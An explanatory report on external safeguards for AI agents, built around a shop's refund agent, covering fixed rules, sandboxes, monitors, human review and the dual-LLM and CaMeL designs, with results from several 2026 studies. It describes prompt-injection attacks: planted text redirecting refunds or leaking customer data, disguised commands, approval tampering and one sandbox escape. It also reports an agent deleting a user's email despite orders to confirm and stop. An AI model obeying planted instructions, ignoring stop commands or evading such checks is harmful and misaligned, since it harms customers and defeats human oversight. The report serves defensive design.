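# External safeguards and human review as filters for risk in automated AI systems

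## Where a check can sit and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and ordinary software carries them out, such as searching a database, editing a file or moving money. An external safeguard is a check or limit outside the model that does not rely on the model to behave correctly. It may be code that refuses any payment above a set amount, a second model that examines what the first is about to do, or an employee who must approve an action. Developers add these safeguards because the model makes mistakes and because outsiders can sometimes steer it through the text it reads. The safeguards also make mistakes, letting some harm through and stopping some harmless work.

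Most of the direct evidence on how often they do so dates from 2026 and comes from coding agents, which write and run software for developers. The mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to apply to agents in other fields.

### One refund request, from email to payment

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a $60 refund. The agent reads the email and looks up the order and the courier's delivery notes. It then calls a payment tool with an order number, an amount and a destination account, and replies to the customer. The shop can place a check at six points around this sequence.

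The earliest place for a check is the input, before the model reads the email. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which also uses a refund request as an example, combines several filters at this point: length limits, lists of prohibited terms, a model that flags off-topic messages and another that flags attempts to manipulate the agent. Stopping a request here disrupts little because the agent hasn't acted yet, but this also means the filter can't base its decision on what the agent goes on to do.

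A check can also sit on the material that the agent fetches during the task. The courier's notes did not come from the customer, so a filter on incoming email never checks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safeguards in the company's coding agent, describes a separate probe that scans files, web pages and tool results before the agent reads them. The probe adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. *MAS-Guard* (2026) likewise uses one detector for the user's messages and another for tool results.

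Once the model has proposed the refund, but before the payment tool runs, a check can compare concrete values with the shop's own records. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a program that does this. It treats the proposed call as untrusted and takes its facts from the backend database, so a note claiming that the customer has already agreed counts for nothing. They sort wrong calls into five categories, each with a counterpart at the refund desk:

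- The call is malformed, perhaps because it lacks an order number.
- It conflicts with the current state, because the shop has already refunded the order.
- It comes too early, before the agent has looked the order up.
- It lacks authority, because the order belongs to someone else or the customer never confirmed.
- The shop's policy rules it out whatever the customer agrees to, as with a final-sale item.

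The environment limits what any action can reach, whatever the model proposes. The shop can give the agent a payment credential that can only refund the original card, up to a daily limit. It can also run the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files, networks and programs the agent can access. Anthropic describes the aim of such measures as a hard boundary.

A check can also sit on the output, the reply to the customer, which can do harm even when no payment is made. According to Fortune, Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. No check on a payment tool would have caught that error. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats the output check as the last enforcement point, which can stop a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent.

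Inspection after the agent has acted covers the logs, replies and payments. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists debugging, audit and recovery as uses of such inspection. Its value depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. The shop may be able to recover a misdirected $60 the next morning, but not a customer database that the agent deleted without a backup.

A check examines only what passes through the point where it sits. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and a check on tool calls covers only some of them. If the refund agent can also run scripts, a script might contact the payment provider directly, and the check on the payment tool would never run. Monitoring from inside the operating system covers far more routes but does not record the content of requests, so it can show a connection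 to the payment provider without showing whose money moved. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, warns of a similar gap where several agents work in a chain. Input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that produces the final answer, so the documentation advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

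### Four sources of harm

A refund request can go wrong for quite different reasons. In an honest mistake, the agent misreads the situation, for example by picking the wrong one of a customer's two orders. In an action beyond what the user wanted, the agent does more than it was asked, such as refunding the kettle as requested but also cancelling the rest of the order. Only the refund was within the authorization scope, the set of actions and targets that the user has permitted for the task. Prompt injection is text planted in material the AI reads, meant to make it follow someone else's instructions, such as a line in the delivery notes that redirects the money. In deliberate misuse, the customer causes the harm by lying about the crack or claiming a stranger's order.

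Anthropic uses a similar division but has a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, in place of misuse by the user. In all of its cases the defense is to block the action, and a check on actions can do that without information about the motive. The cause matters more for deciding where to put the check.

| Checking point | Honest mistake | Action beyond the request | Prompt injection | Deliberate misuse |
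|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | No | No | Only if the planted text arrives with the email | Sometimes, from the wording |
| Fetched material | Rarely | No | Yes, if the check recognizes the planted text | Sometimes, if records contradict the claim |
| Proposed action | Yes, against the order record | Yes, against the customer's request | Yes, from a wrong payee or amount | Only if the refund breaks a rule |
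| Environment | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Output | If the error appears in the reply | If the reply mentions the extra step | If the reply leaks data | Rarely |
| Inspection afterwards | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Often only across many cases |

The proposed action is the most informative single point to check, provided the check has something to compare it with. For example, a check with access to the order database but not the customer's email would approve an otherwise valid refund for the wrong order. Misuse is harder to catch, because when a customer lies about a cracked kettle, the refund still has the right customer, order and amount. Asking for a photograph might expose the lie, or an employee might notice that the same address has reported four cracked kettles.

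### Kinds of check

A fixed rule is a check written as ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input and state. An example is "No refund may exceed the price of the order." Fixed rules are exact, but they cover only conditions that somebody foresaw and that the available data can express. A classifier is a trained model that scores content or actions as allowed or not allowed. It can handle phrasings that nobody listed in advance, and its operator has to choose the score at which it blocks.

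An AI reviewer is a separate model call that approves or blocks a proposed action in place of a person. It can make judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether "sort out my kettle" covers a replacement as well as a refund. Human review is a person's decision on a single input, output, plan or action, before or after it takes effect. The shop can also combine these and have an automated check pass doubtful cases to an employee, which is called escalation.

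Terminology in the field is loose. OpenAI calls all kinds of automatic checks "guardrails", and Anthropic uses "transcript classifier" for a component that does the job of an AI reviewer. "Validator" is a convenient word for any component that accepts or rejects an input, an output or a proposed action before it takes effect.

### Why an instruction to the model does not count

The shop could write "never refund more than $200 without approval" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. This takes almost no effort and will often work, but it is not an external safeguard because it depends on the model following the instruction. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security organization, says that developers should not use the system prompt as a security control. It recommends putting authorization checks outside the model,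 where they can run deterministically and leave a record for auditors.

One reason is that language models make no inherent distinction between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. It receives the shop's $200 limit and a planted line in the delivery notes in the same form, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the limit.

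An instruction can also fail without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email anyway, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, which condenses a long session to fit the limited text a model can work with. The agent reportedly kept going despite repeated commands to stop. A mail tool that required a click from Yue before deleting anything would not have depended on the instruction surviving compaction.

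Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. Safety training, like a prompt, shapes what the model tries to do but doesn't enforce rules. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents an external verifier as a complement to training, meant to catch the mistakes a trained model still makes.

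### Miss rate, false-block rate and prevalence

A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless cases it stops. Technical papers usually call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Because each rate is a fraction of a different group, combining them into one overall error rate also requires the prevalence, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

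In this example, the refund agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous (a prevalence of 0.1%). The check has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The check catches nine of the ten dangerous actions and stops about 100 harmless ones. Of roughly 109 blocks, nine are correct, or about one in twelve. With prevalence p, miss rate m and false-block rate f, the general formula is:

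correct share of blocks = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When harmful events are rare, a detector with good nominal performance still produces many false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes the failure to account for this, the base-rate fallacy, in connection with AI monitors. Many readers make this error when they expect a check that catches 90% of dangers to be right most of the time when it blocks. If one case in a thousand is dangerous and the check wrongly blocks 1% of safe cases, lowering the miss rate hardly helps, because even a check that missed nothing would be right in only about one block out of eleven. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1%, while still catching 90% of dangers, would make nearly half of the blocks correct.

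Published figures also depend on prevalence. *StepShield* (2026) applies the same formula to a test set in which 8.1% of the cases were dangerous. At that prevalence, and with the same two error rates, the refund check would be right in almost nine out of ten blocks. A vendor could quote that figure truthfully, but a shop where one action in a thousand is dangerous would learn little from it. The choice of harmless test cases matters too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that detectors flag harmless cases more often when those cases resemble attacks. A false-block rate measured on easy cases will therefore be misleadingly low.

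The refund check prevents nine harms but makes about 100 needless blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harms are and what happens after a block. If the agent can try another way, a needless block only causes one retry. If an employee has to open every blocked case, the shop pays for 109 reviews to find nine real problems. The miss rate also doesn't measure the size of losses, so the one dangerous action that got through might be a $20 error or the largest loss of the year.

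The shop cannot calculate either error rate from its logs alone. The logs record 109 blocks in 10,000 actions, but not which blocks were correct. To find the false-block rate, someone has to determine which of the blocked actions were harmless. The miss rate is harder to find because the missed case is among the 9,891 allowed actions, which nobody had a reason to review.

Counting errors per action rather than per request can also mislead. If a refund request takes ten actions and the check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless action, it will wrongly block almost 10% of harmless requests at least once.

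### Time, cost and reliability

Two checks with the same error rates can still differ greatly in practice, for example in how long they delay an action. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers start the agent only after an input check has passed, or run both at once. Running both at once shortens the wait, but the agent may do work that has to be thrown away if the check fails. That is tolerable if the agent has only drafted a reply, but not if it has already sent money. Human review can take hours, so the toolkit can also save a paused task and resume it once the reviewer decides.

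Cost per decision is separate from delay. A fixed rule costs almost nothing each time it runs, though somebody has to write and maintain it. An AI reviewer costs a model call, and human review costs wages. A slow check may be cheap, since a case can wait overnight for a review that takes an employee thirty seconds.

Reliability here means whether a check gives an answer at all, and whether it gives the same answer to the same case. A fixed rule does both as long as its data source is available. A model may answer differently on a second run, and people become less attentive as routine approval requests pile up, an effect known as approval fatigue. Designers also have to decide whether a check that gives no answer should block the action (failing closed) or allow it (failing open).

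Suppose the refund check is out of service for 2% of actions, dangerous and harmless alike. If it fails open, its miss rate rises from 10% to 11.8%. If it fails closed, the miss rate falls slightly, but the number of harmless actions it stops rises from about 100 to about 300. OpenAI recommends failing closed when the review of a sensitive cybersecurity action times out. A shop might reasonably do the same for a $60 refund, since the customer can wait until the check is running again.

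## Limiting actions with fixed rules and sandboxes

Fixed rules and sandboxes cost little to run and behave predictably, so designers usually install them before any check that needs a model or a person. Designers first take away tools and credentials, because an agent can't misuse what it doesn't have. They then add checks on each request, limits on the total across many requests, and a sandbox around any code the agent still runs.

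### Taking away tools and credentials

The starting principle, which security engineers call least privilege, is that each component gets only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs to look up orders, read delivery notes, request refunds and send replies, but not to run scripts, change prices or search other customers' accounts. Limiting the agent's credentials matters as much as limiting its tools. If its own process holds the payment provider's master key, removing a "transfer money" tool achieves little, since any code the agent manages to run could use the key directly. It is safer to keep the key in a separate refund service that accepts requests from the agent and makes the payments itself.

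Some agents don't need permission to change anything. In one set of tests, Sankar and colleagues gave the agent permission only to read the customer's own records and public data. This restriction would suit an agent that only answers questions about orders.

Removing tools is harder when nobody knows in advance what a task will need. Tool Filter, a published defense, uses the user's request to choose a fixed set of tools before work begins. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested it in *RATION* on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the tasks. Removing tools is easier at a refund desk, where nearly every request calls for the same few tools.

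### Typed requests and checked values

A typed request has fixed fields, each accepting only one kind of value. For a refund, the fields could be an order number, an amount in cents and a reason from a list of six. The refund service rejects a request with a missing field, a negative amount or an unlisted reason. The request has no field for a destination account, because the service always pays the card used for the purchase. Even if an instruction planted in the delivery notes persuades the agent to send the money elsewhere, the agent cannot pass the new account number to the service.

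Free text is much harder to check than structured input. The same deletion can be written as many different shell commands (lines of text that tell an operating system which program to run), and a rule that searches for forbidden words has to cover all of them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that also accepts typed records, each with an operation from a closed list, a full file path and typed arguments, so the program that checks these records never has to interpret a command.

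Once the fields are fixed, rules can check their values. An allowlist permits only the values on it, while a denylist blocks only the values on it. Omissions from an allowlist are easier to notice, because they stop harmless work and somebody complains. A value missing from a denylist lets a dangerous action through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Most businesses already have rules like these in prose, but the software behind the agent may not enforce them. The airline policy in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, states twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out. Language models can draft the missing code. In the same study, a single model call turned the airline policy into 16 rules for the six tools that change data, and the rules gave the correct result in 32 of 33 hand-written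 tests. Sankar and colleagues covered the enforceable parts of three service policies with 45 rules, which a model drafted and people corrected.

New rules need to be tested on past cases before they block anything. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the first version of the generated airline code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct calls. The researchers then ran the code on logged calls from training tasks and showed the model up to 16 of the calls the code had flagged. The repaired version flagged 1.4% of correct calls on tasks held back for testing. If the code crashes, it fails open, meaning it reports "no violation" and lets the call through, which would be the wrong choice for refunds.

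### Rules for the refund agent

The shop's refund service could apply the rules below to every request. The dollar amounts and time periods are illustrative.

| Rule | What the service compares | If the request fails |
|---|---|---|
| The order belongs to the verified customer | Order and account records | Block |
| The courier delivered the order within the past 30 days | Delivery record | Send to an employee |
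| The item is not a final-sale item | Product catalogue | Block |
| The refund does not exceed the price paid, less earlier refunds on the order | Payment record | Block |
| The refund is at most $200 | Amount in the request | Send to an employee |
| The customer has had fewer than three automatic refunds in 90 days | Refund history | Send to an employee |
| The agent's refunds for the day, including this one, total at most $2,000 | Running total | Hold and alert an employee |

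The $60 refund for the cracked kettle passes all seven. If a customer reports a fourth cracked kettle within the 90 days, the case goes to an employee, even though each claim looks valid by itself.

The limit per refund and the daily total protect against different losses. With only the limit per refund, a malfunctioning agent that issued a $200 refund every second would pay out $12,000 in a minute. With both limits, automatic refunds can cost the shop at most $2,000 a day. The shop can rely on that maximum without knowing how often its other checks miss bad requests.

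That guarantee holds only if the service checks and updates the total in a single database operation. Otherwise, if the total is $1,850 and two requests for $150 arrive together, the service could check both before recording either. Both would pass, and the total would reach $2,150.

A daily limit also holds up valid claims on unusual days. After a bad batch of kettles, valid claims might use up the $2,000 by noon, and later customers would have to wait for an employee. The shop can base the limit on its own records. If claims on the busiest normal day of the past year totaled $1,700, a limit of $2,000 would rarely cause delays.

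### Limits for one task

A user's request often contains limits, such as an address to write to or a maximum to spend. RATION, which Du and colleagues built at the AI company Perplexity, turns these into rules. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request, which Du and colleagues assume is trustworthy, and extracts three kinds of limit: permitted values, a maximum for one action and a maximum for the whole task. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against these limits and blocks any call that violates them.

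RATION also sets limits that the user never stated. The researchers sorted earlier requests into categories and recorded what the agent had done in each one. If a tool never appeared in a category's past runs, RATION bars it from new tasks in that category. It also sets numerical limits on total tool calls, calls that change data or contact someone outside, and tokens used. Each limit is the 95th percentile of past harmless runs.

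About one harmless run in twenty will therefore exceed any given threshold, which is too many to block outright. Instead, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider it against the original request, and then raises the threshold by half. RATION is meant to catch harm that builds up from permitted steps. In one of the researchers' examples, planted text gets an agent to restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service unavailable even though the agent has permission for each restart.

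Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defenses on four benchmarks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. Ranges cover several defenses of the same kind.

| Defense | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
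| None | 39 / 81 | 54 / 68 | 63 / 86 | 47 / 78 |
| Reminders or markings in the prompt (3) | 31–33 / 76–78 | 32–47 / 62–73 | 42–54 / 82–87 | 40–45 / 35–84 |
| Detectors of planted instructions (3) | 22–38 / 45–80 | 1–35 / 2–67 | 9–36 / 51–85 | 38–44 / 79–81 |
| Re-running the agent to see what prompted an action (2) | 27–28 / 63–70 | 2 / 8–37 | 3 / 77–78 | 37–38 / 80–82 |
| Keeping untrusted text away from the acting model (2) | 21–28 / 63–69 | 0 / 0–13 | 0–1 / 43–51 | 19–39 / 44–45 |
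| Tool Filter (fixed set of tools) | 11 / 29 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 35 | 10 / 57 |
| Progent (rules on tools and arguments) | 31 / 77 | 2 / 7 | 7 / 81 | 1 / 81 |
| DRIFT (rules that adapt during the task) | 29 / 68 | 5 / 37 | 9 / 73 | 10 / 78 |
| RATION | 17 / 80 | 1 / 63 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 80 |

Several defenses matched RATION's security on at least one benchmark, but they usually left many tasks unfinished. Progent did as well as RATION on ASB, but with it the agent completed only 7% of its tasks on AgentDyn. On DTap's customer-service tasks, which are the closest to a refund desk, RATION cut attack success from 40.6% to 4.0%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 94.4% to 92.5%. On medical tasks, attack success fell much less, from 48.5% to 39.4%. This may be partly because RATION checks tool calls but not whether written answers are correct.

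Most of the benefit came from the simplest limits. On AgentDyn, permitted values and limits on single actions cut attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%, adding the list of permitted tools to 5.9%, and adding the percentile thresholds to 1.4%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds did not change attack success. A designer with little time should start with the limits that users state themselves.

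Some of the drops in the table are weak evidence about newer models. The tests on AgentDyn and AgentDojo used GPT-4.1 because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack on those benchmarks without any defense. The DTap results are a better guide because they come from GPT-5.4. Attackers who could adapt to RATION succeeded in up to 15.7% of telecom cases, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. All of those adaptive successes relied on changing a part of the configuration that the design treated as safe, and the rate fell to 1.2% after the researchers protected that part.

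RATION used about a third more tokens than the undefended agent on the telecom tasks. It also needs past runs to learn from. When it learned from invented requests instead, attack success hardly changed, but completion of harmless tasks on ASB fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

### Confining the code that still runs

Rules on tool calls don't control code that the agent writes and runs itself. Suppose the refund agent writes a short script to shrink customers' photographs. The shop can run the script in a sandbox with access to one folder and no network connection, so a bad script can damage the photographs but can't send customer data anywhere.

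According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, the sandbox's limits apply to the agent's built-in file tools and to every program it starts. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. A third mode removes the sandbox. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission to go beyond the boundary, which either a person or an AI reviewer can grant or refuse. Work inside the boundary needs no approval, which reduces approval fatigue. For a specific exception, OpenAI suggests a rule that permits one kind of command rather than widening the whole sandbox.

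A monitor at the edge of a small virtual machine can add very little delay. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, measured about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. Such a monitor covers scripts as well as tool calls, but it can't detect the business meaning of an action, so the refund service should still enforce the rules on which refunds an order allows. An agent that both moves money and runs code needs both kinds of limit.

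### Jing's test of rules and a sandbox together

Jing measured how much each layer contributes, using a design based on separation of duties. In accounting, this principle says that whoever proposes a sensitive transaction must not also approve it. Jing's design has four roles:

- The planner, which is the AI agent, drafts an action.
- The policy gate, a program with a file of 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or asks a person.
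- The executor runs the approved actions.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The gate, the rules and the log all sit where the agent can't change them.

Each approval covers one exact version of a file and works only once. The gate computes a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and the executor checks it again just before running the file, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless script and then substitute another. Refunds need the same protection. If an employee approves a $60 refund for one order, the agent must not be able to use that approval to refund $600 or to refund $60 twice.

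The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 dangerous actions in disguise, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 technical faults such as a missing rules file. Jing ran eight versions of the system, from no protection to the full design. Attack success is the share of disguised actions that got through, out of the 117 that could really have run. These are the five versions that allow a direct comparison:

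| Version | Attack success | Harmless tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that check the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a second check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The second check of the bytes raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%, but it did nothing against disguised commands. The sandbox alone accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7% (36 cases to nine). A version that accepted only typed requests let through 22.2% of the disguised actions that fitted that form, but there were only 18 of them, so the figure is very uncertain.

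The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, not from running every case. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised actions in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect, and one of those five escaped the sandbox by deleting a file outside the permitted area. The two rates are close partly by luck, because the model had predicted five entirely different actions. Firmer evidence that the sandbox matters comes from 88 actions that Jing ran both with and without it. Of these, 45 (51.1%) went ahead without the sandbox but were stopped by it.

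The estimate of how often harmless work is blocked rests on six denials in 54 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. Jing first calculated a rate of 20.4% from eleven denials, then found that five of them were errors in the model. The other six happened because the gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox didn't allow the agent to change, so the gate approved actions that then failed. Designers can avoid many of these denials by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries.

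Jing also tried simply instructing the model, giving three commercial models a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Depending on the model, between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised actions got through, and the five runs of a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. The models did stop fewer harmless tasks, at most 3.3%. For both the prompt and the gate, Jing counted a request for confirmation as if the action had gone ahead, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. Both approaches might do better with a person there to refuse.

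In less hostile conditions, agents rarely test the limits. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents ordinary programming tasks that included temptations, such as a forbidden shortcut. A gate in front of the test service recorded attempts to cross a boundary in five of 90 steps, all by one agent, and blocked every one. Without the gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in seven of 45 runs. Dhuri also wanted to know whether a file of written rules reduces such attempts, but the question remained open because there were few attempts and an error in the run script kept the gate on in most of the relevant runs.

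### Defects that only running the system revealed

Jing's tests exposed four defects that a review of the design had not found. First, a programming error made two kinds of typed request fail every time. The system recorded these failures as denials, so the error made it look stricter. Second, approvals covered the description of an action but not the file itself. Two of seven tampering tests deleted a decoy file before Jing fixed this. The third defect let an agent reuse an old approval.

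The fourth defect was that the log lost records without warning when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Making the processes take turns ended the losses, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. A shop that calculated its daily refund total from such a log would undercount its payments and allow more than $2,000 in refunds. The log also slowed the gate as it grew. At 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds, or 228 after Jing improved the search. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day would reach that size in a month or two.

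All of these results come from one author, who built both the system and the benchmark and ran them on a single Windows computer. Jing chose the mix of attacks, so 7.7% doesn't predict how often a real attacker would succeed. The comparison between versions is more useful, particularly for the sandbox, which is the only difference between two of them.

### What rules cannot express

*trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight duties for an agent that handles refunds. Code can enforce most of them. It can require the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, open the refund policy and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. It can also limit the refund to the authorized amount and send ineligible cases to an employee. The other two duties are harder to enforce. The agent must use only details from the request or earlier results, which requires a design that tracks where data came from.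 It must also tell the customer only what the records support, and checking this requires understanding the reply. Code also can't confirm that the agent understood the refund policy, only that it opened it.

Developers run into the same limits with coding agents. Many write prohibitions in an instruction file that the agent reads, but nothing enforces them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 such files for Claude Code and asked how many of their security rules the product's built-in permissions and sandbox settings could enforce in full. A language model picked out 870 security rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample of its work. Only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control under the strictest standard, and about 16% did under the loosest.

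Yan describes four kinds of condition that the built-in controls fail to capture:

- **Circumstances.** A developer wants to publish a package only when making a release. A permission rule can block the publishing command or ask every time, but it can't recognize a release.
- **Content.** A ban on saving passwords in the project depends on what a file contains, while permission rules match commands and file locations.
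- **Meaning or system state.** A program may read a certain database field but never change it, and a rule about file locations can't make that distinction.
- **Data flow.** Only requests to an AI provider may leave the network. A list of permitted sites doesn't fully express that.

Fixed rules in general could enforce more than the 4.4%, because Yan left out any control that requires programming. A scanner that looks for passwords in files is ordinary code and would cover part of the second kind. The language model classified another 51.3% of the rules as enforceable with custom code, 20.8% as needing open-ended judgment, and 11.4% as depending on information the platform didn't have. This breakdown is rough, and no person checked it. If the labels are about right, nearly a third of the rules are beyond any fixed check. Yan's search found only about two thirds of the security rules in the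 files, so the figures may not hold for the rest.

Neither the instruction file nor the agent shows which prohibitions a control enforces. The refund shop could keep its own list of prohibitions and write the control that enforces each one beside it. The list would name a control for "No refund above $200 without approval" but not for "Offer a goodwill refund only if the customer has a fair complaint", and the shop would have to leave that second decision to a person or a model.

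### Where rules are brittle

Critics say fixed rules are brittle because attackers can find wording that the rule's author missed, and because ordinary work fails when it departs from what the author expected. The criticism about wording is right for rules that search command text. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of command denylists in real use are fragile, according to figures Yan quotes from *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field. Jing's text rules let through 43.6% of disguised actions. The criticism applies much less to a rule that compares a typed value with a record, because an attacker can't disguise an amount such as 6,000 cents by rewording it. The attacker would have to stay within the limits, perhaps by making many small refunds, and the limit on the daily total caps how much those could earn.

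How much ordinary work fails depends on how the system handles actions that no rule settles. Hempel and colleagues built a monitor that allows an action if the values that steer it come from a trusted source. Agents completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo when the monitor refused everything else, but 85.1% when it passed the unsettled actions to a language model, with no measurable loss of security. The rules still settled 83% of actions in the harmless runs, so the slower check handled only the rest. Strict rules disrupt less ordinary work where a written policy already covers most cases. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied rules on eligibility, identity checks and refund details to customer-service agents, and found that enforcement improved compliance without reducing task success.

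Rules also go out of date, and it is easier to notice when a rule has become too strict than when it has become too loose. If the shop starts selling $900 ovens, the $200 limit will send every full oven refund to an employee, and somebody will soon ask for a change. If the payment provider adds a second way to issue refunds, the running total may omit refunds issued that way, and no blocked request will alert anyone to the gap.

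## Keeping untrusted data from steering actions

Rules on the refund service limit what a misled agent can do, but they don't stop planted text from misleading it. Prompt injection works because the same model reads the customer's email and chooses the next action. A developer can filter the email before that model reads it, or change the design so that the model choosing the actions never reads the email.

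A filter estimates whether text contains an attack. Any attack it misses reaches the agent intact, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. A design that separates reading from acting only needs to track where each piece of text came from, which ordinary code can do without recognizing attacks.

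### One model plans and another reads

The basic version uses two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes three components:

- The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text, but has no tools.
- The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

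Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and the worst that model can do is write a bad summary.

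Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. It must never pass on free text, which could contain the attack.

In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind pointed out a remaining weakness in this design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as intended, but the document goes to the wrong person. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow (which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions) from data flow (the values that go into them). Using two models protects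 the control flow but not the data flow.

### How CaMeL checks the values

The DeepMind team's own system, CaMeL, also protects the values. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the policies are small Python functions that run at the moment of the call because some of the facts they need may not be available earlier.

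Computer scientists call this information-flow control. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rules for a value z computed from values x and y:

- z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), so only people who may read both x and y may read z.

For example, if staff and the customer may read an order, but only staff may read a fraud note about it, then only staff may read a message based on both.

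### The refund agent with a planted instruction

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Anyone can email a refund desk, so the trusted request there has to come from the shop rather than from the customer's email. It would be a standing instruction to find the order, refund the original card if the policy allows it, and reply.

Suppose the email about the $60 kettle also contains a planted line telling the agent to pay a different account and send back other customers' addresses. The plan might look like this:

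```
email = read_email(ticket)
claim = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number and amount", email)
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
refund(order.number, claim.amount, order.card)
send_reply(ticket, "We have refunded your order.")
```

1. The privileged model writes this program before anything opens the email. The program contains one refund and one reply. It has no step that exports addresses, and the email can't add one.
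2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns an order number and an amount. It can't call a tool, and its answer has no field for an account number. The planted line might still mislead it into returning $600 instead of $60. Both values inherit the untrusted label.
4. The interpreter looks up the order. The record comes from the shop's own database, but the email determined which record, so cautious tracking labels the result as untrusted too.
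5. Before the refund, the interpreter runs the refund policy. A policy that accepted only trusted values would refuse every refund, because the email influenced all three of them. The shop therefore writes an exception. The order must belong to the verified customer, the card must be the one used for that order, and the amount must not exceed the price paid. A $60 refund passes, and a $600 refund fails.
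6. Before the reply, the interpreter checks that the customer may read everything in it. The fixed sentence passes. If the plan had added the staff-only fraud note, the interpreter would have blocked the message.

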